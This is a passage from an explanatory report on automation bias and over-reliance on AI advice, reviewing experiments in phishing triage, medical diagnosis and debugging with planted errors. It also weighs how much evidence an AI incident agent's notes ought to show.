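Real models fall in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar overlap in forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google,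 and suggests shared training data as one reason.

The same thing happened with security alerts. All five methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested on GPT-4.1 missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts. If each method had missed as many alerts as it did, but independently of the others, the overlap would have been about nine. Some of those 26 alerts were probably hard to detect, which is also a reason not to expect a second opinion to catch them.

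Agreement between independent models can still help confirm an answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), three models from different families solved competition maths problems without seeing one another's work, and their agreement was a good indicator of which answers were correct. Having one model judge 12 of its own attempts brought almost no improvement. Unlike a maths problem, though, an incident may not come with all the information needed to solve it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* describes agents that use different diagnostic methods in separate sessions, and counts their agreement as support. This should reduce shared reasoning mistakes, but if the logs don't include the crucial event, no method will find it in them.

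Disagreement between agents may be a more useful signal than agreement. *FCP* (2026), a study of checking AI-written code and specifications, found that every form of agreement it examined failed at least once. In the same study, all 45 disagreements between two AI translations of hardware requirements exposed real errors. Two agents that name different causes can't both have the full answer, so the operator at least knows that the cause is still uncertain.

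### Anchoring and time pressure

Like agents, operators can anchor on an early answer, giving it too much weight even when they have access to all the evidence. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) recounts an experiment in which legal professionals threw dice before choosing a sentence for an offender. Their sentences shifted towards the number they threw, even though it was obviously irrelevant.

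The order in which people see information also matters. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants estimated quantities after reading background information and seeing an anchor number. Their estimates ended up 68% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came after the background, but only 51% of the way when it came first. Investigation notes usually put the cause first, so they may have the stronger anchoring effect, although its size could be quite different for a diagnosis than for a number.

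In an experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*) found that those whose tool recommended an answer performed as well as those whose tool was built around hypotheses, but settled for less evidence and made a different mix of errors. Measuring only accuracy would have missed these differences. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

Anchoring distorts two inputs to the checking rule, because it makes the note seem more likely to be right and makes the check less effective, since the operator looks for signs of the suggested cause. The agent may have been anchored before the operator was, as in an example from Riddell and colleagues where the model planned to examine three machines but examined only one.

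Under the rule, time pressure justifies skipping a check only in some cases. During an outage, each minute spent checking or lost to a wrong fix adds a minute of downtime. If a minute of downtime becomes twice as expensive, both sides of the inequality double and the decision stays the same. Urgency does favour acting at once when a fault is spreading, as in Meta's 28-hour network failure, or when most of the possible loss does not come from downtime.

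Research on how time pressure affects people's use of advice is mixed. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made people less accurate and worse at deciding when to use AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists' assessments, time pressure didn't change how often people abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice, though there were few such cases. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites evidence that when people are rushed, giving them advice before they form their own view saves time with similar accuracy. So putting the conclusion first can be reasonable for a 3 a.m. alert, even though it anchors the reader.

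### The hardest cases with the least practice

The checking rule treats the operator's skill as fixed, but automation can reduce it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be rare and difficult. Operators used to learn how the plant behaved by running it every day. Once a machine runs it, they get less practice but still have to take over when something unusual happens.

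Bainbridge also noticed that operators needed time to understand the current state of a plant, and that some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly hasn't had that preparation and must act on very little information. An engineer who wakes to a finished diagnosis is in much the same position.

If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't reliably check those decisions and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants were relying on people who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation would not have their skills.

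*AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) applies the argument to on-call work and predicts that most incidents will get shorter while the complex ones get much longer. Kalache works for Rootly, which has helped build incident simulations, so the company has an interest in the problem. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) expects a worse version where agents can make changes themselves, because people would join only after the agents had tried and failed, and would have to separate the original fault from the failed repairs. Neither author offers data to support these predictions.

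A good overall record can also hide an agent's poor accuracy on unusual incidents, where the operator's check matters most. Suppose an agent is right about 95% of routine incidents and 40% of unusual ones, and 5% of incidents are unusual. Its overall accuracy is about 92%. Suppose also that a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that each missed error wastes an hour. An operator who applies the overall accuracy to every note will skip the check, because it would save only 3.7 minutes on average. For an unusual incident, the expected saving is 28.8 minutes. If the operator is out of practice and catches only 30% of errors, the saving falls to 10.8 minutes. The check is still worth making, but the operator will miss most of the wrong notes.

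### When following a wrong note is reasonable

Researchers commonly define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains. By that definition, an operator who follows the checking rule will sometimes over-rely. In the second row of the table, the operator is right to skip the check, even though this means following a wrong note five times in 100, because the time saved on the other 95 outweighs the harm from those errors.

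Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the common definition can lead researchers to the wrong remedy. For example, an engineer and a note might disagree in 100 incidents, with the note right in 70, the engineer in 20, and neither in ten. If the engineer follows the note 80 times, and is equally likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong, they will on average follow 24 wrong notes and reject 14 right ones, which looks like too much trust. But they will find the right cause only 60 times on average, compared with 70 if they always followed the note.

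Telling this engineer to be more sceptical would make things worse. The engineer's problem is telling good notes from bad ones, and someone who could do that perfectly would be right 90 times. Guo and colleagues call the resulting drop in performance discrimination loss. They separate it from reliance loss, the drop caused by following the AI too often or too rarely overall. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats over-reliance as a choice that depends on the effort of checking and the benefit of being right.

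This is a good reason not to call every followed error automation bias, but the operator's trust still has to rest on a realistic estimate of how often notes like this one are right, and almost no team publishes such a figure. Under the rule, people should also check more when the stakes are higher, but they may do the opposite. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer over their decisions but tended to defer more to wrong AI advice, although the difference was not statistically significant.

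The incidents at Meta and Amazon are hard to classify because neither company has said how reliable its tool had been or how long a check would have taken. But the possible loss at Meta was large. If the employee could have known that the step might change who had access, a five-minute check would have been worthwhile even if the note had a 99% chance of being right.

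## Experiments on people given wrong AI advice

Researchers can measure how wrong advice affects people by planting errors in an AI's output and comparing the decisions of people who see it with those of people who don't. In the experiment closest to incident triage, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), professional security analysts sorted emails with help from a Microsoft agent. They missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly labeled safe, while analysts working without the agent missed 17% of those attacks. Medical experiments have found similar effects, but no published trial appears to have tested on-call engineers.

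### One false alarm and one false all-clear

A phishing email pretends to come from a trusted sender to steal a password or money. Employees report suspicious emails, and analysts pick out the real attacks. Bono started with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them to be attacks. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono made up mistakes. For ten of the attacks, Bono changed the verdict to an all-clear and added a plausible justification. For example, Bono gave an attack posing as Microsoft 365 the justification from a harmless Microsoft 365 email. Bono also prepared false alarms for five harmless emails.

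The 167 analysts came from outside Microsoft, and each judged 25 emails. Every queue contained four attacks and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, one attack with a false all-clear, and one harmless email with a false alarm. Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random:

- **Control** (52 analysts) got the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Aware** (56 analysts) got the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the five flagged emails first.
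- **Blind** (59 analysts) got the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but no verdicts and no mention of AI.

Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's alarms and 95% of its all-clears were correct, which was true of their queues. All the analysts could check the agent's verdicts against a screenshot of each email, its text, its links and pictures of the linked pages.

| Type of email | Number per queue | Aware group's errors | Control group's errors |
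| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack, correctly flagged | 4 | 12% missed | 18% missed |
| Attack, wrongly cleared | 1 | 46% missed | 17% missed |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 19 | 14% called attacks | 35% called attacks |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 1 | 54% called attacks | 48% called attacks |

The false alarms seem to have done little damage. Just over half of the Aware group agreed with them, but so did nearly half of the controls, who had never seen the agent's verdict. Those emails probably looked suspicious anyway. Bono concludes that analysts don't automatically accept the agent's alarms. That may be right, but each analyst saw only one false alarm, and the groups were so small that the results are consistent with anything from a 13-point drop in errors to a 24-point rise.

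The false all-clears misled people. The groups differed by 29 percentage points (plausibly anywhere from about 12 to 46), and chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. The language models in *Trusting the Tool* were also misled by false assurances, but not by false alarms.

After reading AI reports on failed software tests, an engineer at Westermo, which makes network equipment, said in a focus group that if the agent says something looks normal, "you might not even think about looking there" (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026, *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*). The six participants also expected a wrong conclusion to keep influencing an investigation after the engineer had put the report aside. This was their opinion, and the researchers didn't test it.

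The order of the emails may explain part of the gap in the phishing trial. After the first five emails, analysts in the Aware group reviewed 20 more, 19 of them harmless, and may have got used to clearing them. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its results could separate the two explanations, but Bono's breakdown of errors by type of email omits that group.

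### Fewer false alarms, more missed attacks

The all-clears also did some good. Compared with the controls, the Aware group raised false alarms on 21 percentage points fewer of the correctly cleared emails. In a queue with 19 of these, that makes 0.21 × 19, or about four fewer false alarms. The one false all-clear led to 0.29 more missed attacks on average. If missing an attack does as much harm as *C* false alarms, seeing the all-clears does more harm than good when

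0.29*C* > 0.21 × 19

which means when *C* is greater than about 14. Allowing for the uncertainty in the 29-point gap, the threshold could be anywhere from about 9 to 32.

In many companies, a missed attack probably does more harm than 14 false alarms. A false alarm might waste a few minutes or block a genuine message, while a successful phishing email can give an intruder a working password. But most missed attacks may do no harm, and Bono doesn't estimate the average harm they do.

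The threshold also depends on how often the agent is wrong. Bono's queues had 19 correct all-clears for every false one. If an agent caught 80% of attacks and 80% of its alarms were correct, the mix of emails in Microsoft's sample would produce about 36 correct all-clears for every false one, and the threshold would rise to about 26. In the earlier example of 1,000 security alerts, where the agent cleared 931 alerts correctly and one wrongly, the threshold would be about 670. These figures assume people would defer to a more accurate agent no more than they did to this one. They would probably defer more, which would lower the threshold.

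The benefit may have been unusually large in this trial because the controls raised so many false alarms. The controls were outsiders who didn't know which senders and newsletters were normal at Microsoft, and attacks made up 20% of their emails, compared with 12% of the original sample. If a company's own analysts wrongly flagged only 10% of harmless emails, and the agent's all-clears reduced this to 4%, the all-clears would prevent about one false alarm per queue. They would do net harm if missing an attack were more than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

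Radiologists made a similar trade-off in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, an experiment with 758 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. With AI support, they missed 23 more cancers but raised 71 fewer false alarms. The experiment also shows how much an artificial mix of cases can change people's behaviour. Radiologists had correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women in the original screening programme, where cancer was rare, but radiologists without AI cleared only 67% of the same women in the experiment. People who expect to find many cancers, or many attacks, raise more false alarms, so an AI's correct all-clears look more useful in such an experiment than they would be in everyday work.

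The analysts' pay also encouraged them to accept the all-clears. Bono gave them four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, and rewarded speed as well. An analyst who accepted all 20 all-clears without reading the emails would have scored 19 points on them. On average, the Aware group scored about 18.5 points on those 20 emails and the controls about 15.7. Some of the missed attacks may therefore have come from a sensible strategy for scoring points rather than from automation bias. The same strategy would be unwise at a company where a missed attack does far more harm than four false alarms.

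### Letting the agent close the emails itself

Bono instead concludes from the same results that the agent should close the emails it considers harmless, and analysts should review only the ones it flags. Analysts tend to agree with the all-clears anyway, so Bono argues that having them read those emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection. Microsoft's product already worked this way. The trial's headline result, that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, also assumes this arrangement and an agent that makes no mistakes. With the error rates and the share of attacks used in the trial, the figure is 3.1.

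The time saved is considerable, although the paper labels the times per email as seconds when they can only be minutes. The Aware group averaged 2.8 for an attack and 1.8 for a harmless email. At those rates, five attacks and 20 harmless emails add up to 50, close to Bono's total of 50.5 for the whole queue. Two minutes is also about right for opening a folder and studying a screenshot, which nobody could do in two seconds.

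Reading the times as minutes, the results for the three ways of working through a queue with five attacks are roughly these:

| Arrangement | Attacks missed | False alarms | Analyst's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst works without the agent | 0.89 | 7.1 | 57 minutes |
| Analyst sees the verdicts and reviews all 25 emails | 0.94 | 3.2 | 50 minutes |
| Agent closes the emails it clears, analyst reviews the other five | 1.48 | 0.5 | 14 minutes |

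The analysts in the first two rows missed about the same number of attacks. The Aware group caught slightly more of the flagged attacks, which nearly made up for the ones it missed because of false all-clears. But that improvement may have been due to chance.

The last row illustrates the main objection to Bono's proposal. Analysts in the Aware group trusted the all-clears too much, but they still caught 54% of the attacks the agent had wrongly cleared. If the agent closes those emails itself, all of those attacks get through. Compared with having analysts review everything with the verdicts in view, automatic closing saves about 36 minutes and 2.7 false alarms per queue but lets through 0.54 more attacks. It is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than losing a little over an hour of an analyst's time and raising about five false alarms. That threshold seems low for an attack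 that could lead to a break-in. But a team with more alerts than it can read might prevent more harm by spending the hour elsewhere, and Bono points out that some companies don't have the staff to review reported emails at all.

Bono reports that automatic closing caused no statistically significant loss of protection, but a trial of this size can't show that the loss is zero. At the trial's error rates, the share of attacks caught fell from 79% to 70%, a drop of nine percentage points, or four after adjusting for the analysts' experience. Bono originally asked whether this share would stay within about three points of manual work, and the adjusted loss is slightly outside that range.

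The agent's perfect score on the original emails doesn't settle the matter either, because they included only 11 attacks. An agent that missed nearly a quarter of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 11. Bono says Microsoft tested the agent internally on much larger samples and found its accuracy close to the 80% used in the trial, which would mean it wrongly cleared about one attack in five. The figures date from before the product's general release, so the agent may have improved.

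Bono works for Microsoft, and the recommendation supports Microsoft's existing product design. But Bono also planted errors and published a result that casts doubt on the agent's all-clears, which most companies that report on their own agents haven't done. The same result suggests a compromise in which the agent closes the emails and analysts who can't see its verdict recheck a sample. The control group, who also couldn't see the verdict, caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared.

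### Wrong advice compared with no advice

In a larger experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses also did worse with wrong AI advice than with none (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*). Each participant reviewed the vital signs and test results of ten past intensive-care patients and rated their concern about each on a ten-point scale. Some also got the AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, some got highlights on the data that mattered most, and some got both.

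The participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance was measured by how well their ratings matched the patients' actual condition, so these percentages aren't error rates. They come from the AI's best and worst cases, and an average over all ten patients would be much less extreme. But a hospital that measured only the average could miss how badly the nurses did in the worst cases.

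The AI performed poorly on some patients whom nurses had no trouble assessing by themselves. When nurses saw its misleading predictions for those patients, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa, even though they had the same data that other nurses had used correctly. Morey and colleagues think the prediction changed how the nurses interpreted the data and that the nurses couldn't reliably tell when the prediction was wrong. They don't attribute the errors to laziness or a deliberate decision to leave the work to the AI.

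The display may have contributed to this. The AI's prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the bar "swept everything else away". Highlighting the relevant data alongside the bar made little difference, even when the data contradicted the prediction.

People can also miss a problem because the AI doesn't flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts that marked suspicious areas. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. This 32-point drop is close to the 29-point gap in the phishing trial. The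 experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* were harder to mislead. The 28 experts first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest. With AI support, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had plenty of time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

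The researchers also counted how often the AI changed an expert's decision. One kind of DNA test requires 25% tumour cells, so they treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share. Experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 of 560 judgements. The AI brought the estimates closer to the truth on average, but 38 of the switches replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, while 29 corrected a mistake.

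Those 38 cases are 7% of the 560 judgements. This understates the risk from a wrong prediction, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right. On the other hand, some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks even without AI, and no group repeated the task unaided to measure this.

The countdown made these harmful switches worse, but not more common. When experts dropped a correct answer for a wrong one, they ended up 19.4 percentage points from the truth on average without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, almost as much as their own earlier estimate. These figures are rough because there were only 19 harmful switches in each condition. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be during an outage, because an engineer can't shift a diagnosis partway towards the agent's answer as they could a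 number.

### Wrong advice compared with right advice

Qazi and colleagues report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* that physicians trained in using AI did worse when some of its advice was wrong. In the summer of 2025, the team gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course covering how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

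Physicians given the original recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors. The difference was 11.6 percentage points before the researchers' adjustment and 14.0 points after it (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones.

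These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap on the flawed cases would be about 23 points. If all six cases were also equally hard, the scores on the flawed cases would be roughly 85% and 62%.

But part of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice, because every physician in the trial had access to AI recommendations. If physicians without AI would have scored 84% on those cases, wrong advice caused nearly all of the gap, whereas a score of 65% would mean that most of it came from the benefit of correct advice and that wrong advice did little harm. In a separate trial that Sánchez describes, access to GPT-4 hardly changed the diagnostic scores of 50 physicians (76% with it and 74% without). That makes it more likely that wrong advice caused most of the gap,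 but the two trials used different cases and different versions of the model.

Sánchez also notes that the trial had no group of untrained physicians. It shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course, but not whether they would have done even worse without the training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, confidence signals raised the scores of physicians with such training by 7.6 points.

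In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammogram findings. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

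| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures may exaggerate the harm. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so it is unknown how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly without one. The BI-RADS scale also has several categories, and a radiologist unsure between two neighbouring ones might reasonably have followed the suggestion.

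Sánchez adds that 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 is far more than radiologists would see from a system in clinical use, and that no patient depended on their answers in the experiment. But a 30% error rate would be quite good for an incident agent. The first hypothesis from Meta's agent is wrong about 60% of the time.

People catch some wrong advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment in which a program recommended manoeuvres, participants followed 56.6% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 75.3% of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

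People can trust advice too much whether it comes from an AI or a human. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This supports Meta's point that bad advice from a human could have caused the same trouble.

An AI system that helps overall can still do some harm when its advice is wrong. Sánchez summarises a Swedish screening trial in which about 106,000 women had their mammograms read with or without AI support. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. The number of cancers that appeared between screening rounds didn't increase, though it might have if the AI had led radiologists to miss many more. Some radiologists may well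 still have trusted a wrong prompt. The experiments with planted errors measure what happens when the AI is wrong, but a hospital would also need to know how often it is wrong.

### Checking by experiment

A radiologist in an experiment gets one set of images and has to give an answer, whereas an engineer with a doubtful triage note can search other logs, compare a healthy machine with a faulty one, or make a small change and see what happens. These options should make wrong diagnoses easier to correct, but only if the engineer chooses to investigate. The phishing analysts had a folder of evidence for every email, and nearly half of them still accepted wrong advice that an email was safe.

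A failed fix is the most useful kind of feedback, because it can lead to a wrong diagnosis being corrected. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents repair faults in live systems, agents repaired 68% to 89% of the faults they had diagnosed correctly. After a wrong diagnosis, their success rate was 25 to 46 percentage points lower, but some still succeeded because they noticed that the fault remained and tried another hypothesis. One agent averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a correct one. If a human engineer needed the same number of attempts, at ten minutes each, the wrong diagnosis would add about 19 minutes. The engineer in the 3:14 a.m. rollback story lost 20 minutes in much the same way.

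A fix can also work when the diagnosis is wrong. The agents in *SREGym* sometimes recognised a familiar symptom and cleared it without understanding the cause. Restarting the payment program in the earlier example would also clear the symptom, and an engineer who saw the graphs improve might take that as proof that a wrong note was right. Being able to test a fix therefore protects engineers less than it seems to.

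An all-clear gives operators no fix to test, so the results of the phishing trial and the breast-screening experiments probably apply quite well to security work. They apply less well to an engineer choosing between possible causes of an outage, who will usually find out within minutes if a fix hasn't restored the service.

The closest experiment to that situation tested ordinary debugging without AI. Alaboudi and LaToza (2020), in *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, gave 20 developers from a graduate software engineering course three small programs to repair, each about 40 lines long. The developers got no help with one program, two possible locations of the fault for another, and two possible explanations with instructions for testing each for the third. Each pair included one wrong suggestion, which always came first.

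The developers were six times more likely to succeed with the two explanations than without help, even though they read the wrong one first. The locations didn't help significantly. An explanation that comes with a test is easy to reject if it's wrong, and the developer then has a second one to try. The developers also needed the suggestions, because on their own they typically thought of only two hypotheses per fault, and only 39% of all their hypotheses were correct.

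This is encouraging for notes that list several causes with a way to test each, but it isn't evidence that a wrong note is harmless. Alaboudi and LaToza never gave a developer only a wrong explanation, as a note with a single wrong cause would. The programs were also tiny, and developers could rerun them in seconds without affecting customers. In a preliminary study, the researchers watched a recorded live stream in which a developer spent about 20 minutes on wrong explanations from a programming website. The developer solved the problem only after two viewers suggested the right explanation.

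Engineers also use an agent for months, while most of these experiments took a single session. People who see an agent fail regularly may learn to distrust it, as the early users of Meta's agent did. Participants in most of these experiments could not learn this way, because nobody told them which suggestions had been wrong.

Long use of AI could also leave people less able to catch mistakes. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a different mix of patients, but Bainbridge predicted this kind of decline for operators who get less practice.

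### The missing trial with on-call engineers

No published trial appears to have given on-call engineers a mixture of right and wrong investigation notes and compared them with engineers who got none. The phishing trial covers a simple yes-or-no decision, and the medical experiments cover a different kind of work. We can therefore still only guess how often a wrong root cause leads an engineer to make a harmful change, or how much it lengthens an outage.

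*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) proposes a similar experiment in security. Researchers would give junior and senior analysts alerts under time pressure, with and without AI help, and vary whether the AI shows its reasoning, sources or confidence. Security practitioners in the paper ranked over-reliance on language models as a bigger concern than the models' tendency to make things up. They worried more about attacks that an over-trusted model might miss than about false alarms.

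Such a trial would be hard to run in a working security centre. Banstola and colleagues ruled out controlled experiments during their 14 months in one because they wanted to disrupt the analysts' work as little as possible. Planting a false all-clear on a real alert would also be dangerous. Researchers could instead test people on the planted faults they use to test agents. They could give one group of engineers a correct note, another a wrong one and a third no note, then measure how long each group took to restore the service and what else they broke.

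About 40 engineers in each group would usually be enough for the trial to detect an effect as big as the one that false all-clears had on the phishing analysts, even if each engineer handled only one incident. A smaller effect would require more people or more incidents per person. Recruiting that many experienced engineers would be expensive, but Microsoft recruited 167 analysts.

The researchers would have to time the engineers rather than ask them how much time they had saved. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, in which software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

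## Showing the evidence behind a conclusion

An operator who gets only a conclusion can either trust it or repeat the investigation. If the agent also shows its evidence, the operator can check the conclusion instead. But each kind of evidence can reveal only some errors, and in several experiments people who got an explanation were more likely to accept a wrong answer.

### What each kind of evidence can reveal

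| What the note includes | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can't reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A written rationale | A contradiction, or an effect that began before its supposed cause | A consistent story that leaves out an important fact |
| Quoted log lines | A message that the agent misread | Other lines that point to a different cause |
| A link from each claim to its query | An invented number, or a search of the wrong hour | A real number that has nothing to do with the failure |
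| Ranked alternative causes | A favoured cause that is barely ahead of another | A cause missing from the list |
| Evidence against the favoured cause | A cause that doesn't fit all the facts | Contrary facts that the agent never looked for |
| A list of what the agent didn't examine | A gap where the real cause might be | A gap that the agent has no record of |

A written rationale is the easiest of these for a language model to produce, but it is probably the least useful because it may not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), one model answered exam problems and a different model wrote arguments for the answers. People said 83% of the time that those arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the first model's actual reasoning.

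Quoted log lines let the operator read the agent's evidence directly, but a detail that appears in failed requests may appear just as often in successful ones. To guard against this, the system in *Log-Insight* (2026) reports how often a detail appears in each group. In one example, a machine's address appeared in 15.3% of the error logs and in none of the logs of successful requests, which makes that machine a good place to look. But most of the error logs didn't contain the address, so a fault on that machine might explain only a small part of the failure. The system copies these figures straight from its analysis, so the language model can't alter them, and engineers can check them in the log database before acting.

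Links to queries are most useful for catching invented or misplaced evidence. Westermo engineers who reviewed AI reports on failed tests told Jansson and colleagues that wrong timestamps could make the quoted lines hard to find, and that they wanted direct links to the logs. Kiro's notes already have such links. According to Somarouthu, the team also added automated checks of arithmetic and alarm status, which removed whole categories of errors that reviewers used to catch. In the AWS example of the slow checkout, however, a link could have confirmed that the connection pool was nearly full, but not that this caused the slowdown.

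An agent can address the question of cause more directly by showing rival causes and contrary evidence. InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026) describes a system that ranks its hypotheses about where a failure began, so an engineer who rejects the first can check the next. Kiro's team gives ambiguous cases to models from three companies and gathers more evidence when their answers differ. A separate challenger agent, like the one in AIDA, can also look for contradictions.

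A list of what the agent didn't examine is the hardest kind of evidence to get right. An engineer could tell from the counts of failed queries in the ARGUS notes by Senja and colleagues that a database didn't respond, but not that the agent had no connection to the system involved, as in the case of the deleted package. The team could cover some of these gaps by writing a list of systems the agent can't reach and adding it to every note.

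A list of completed checks could even make an all-clear too convincing. In a preliminary test for *Trusting the Tool*, a language model correctly judged 10 of 30 pairs of flawed and repaired code. When it had to work through a checklist of safety conditions, it got only five or six pairs right, because it called more of the code safe. An analyst who sees a list of completed checks might react the same way, though the test involved only a model.

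### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested AI explanations with 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% of the time when they also saw an explanation.

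Two opposite effects cancelled out in that average. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's second choice. In a pilot study, this reduced both the harm from wrong answers and the benefit from right ones. In the main study, it didn't improve overall accuracy.

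*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with explanations from a modern chatbot, but better results with sources. In the study, 308 people each answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw an AI's answer to each question, and half of these answers were wrong. The AI's answers came with an explanation, three web links, both or neither.

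| What people saw | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because most people in a pilot study had got the chosen questions wrong without help, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the figures themselves. An explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

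The best format therefore depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, people were right slightly more often with sources alone (52.6%) than with both sources and an explanation (51.5%). If the AI had been right 80% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, they would have been right more often with both (68.5%) than with sources alone (65.1%). The two formats would do equally well if the AI were right about 57% of the time. For an agent like Meta's, which is right less often than that, sources without a persuasive explanation might be safer.

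Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For the question about Brazil, the wrong answer was yes, but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations had contradictions, so those questions may also have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a good reason for an agent to keep the figures in its note, because leaving them out to make the summary consistent may remove the detail that would have exposed the mistake.

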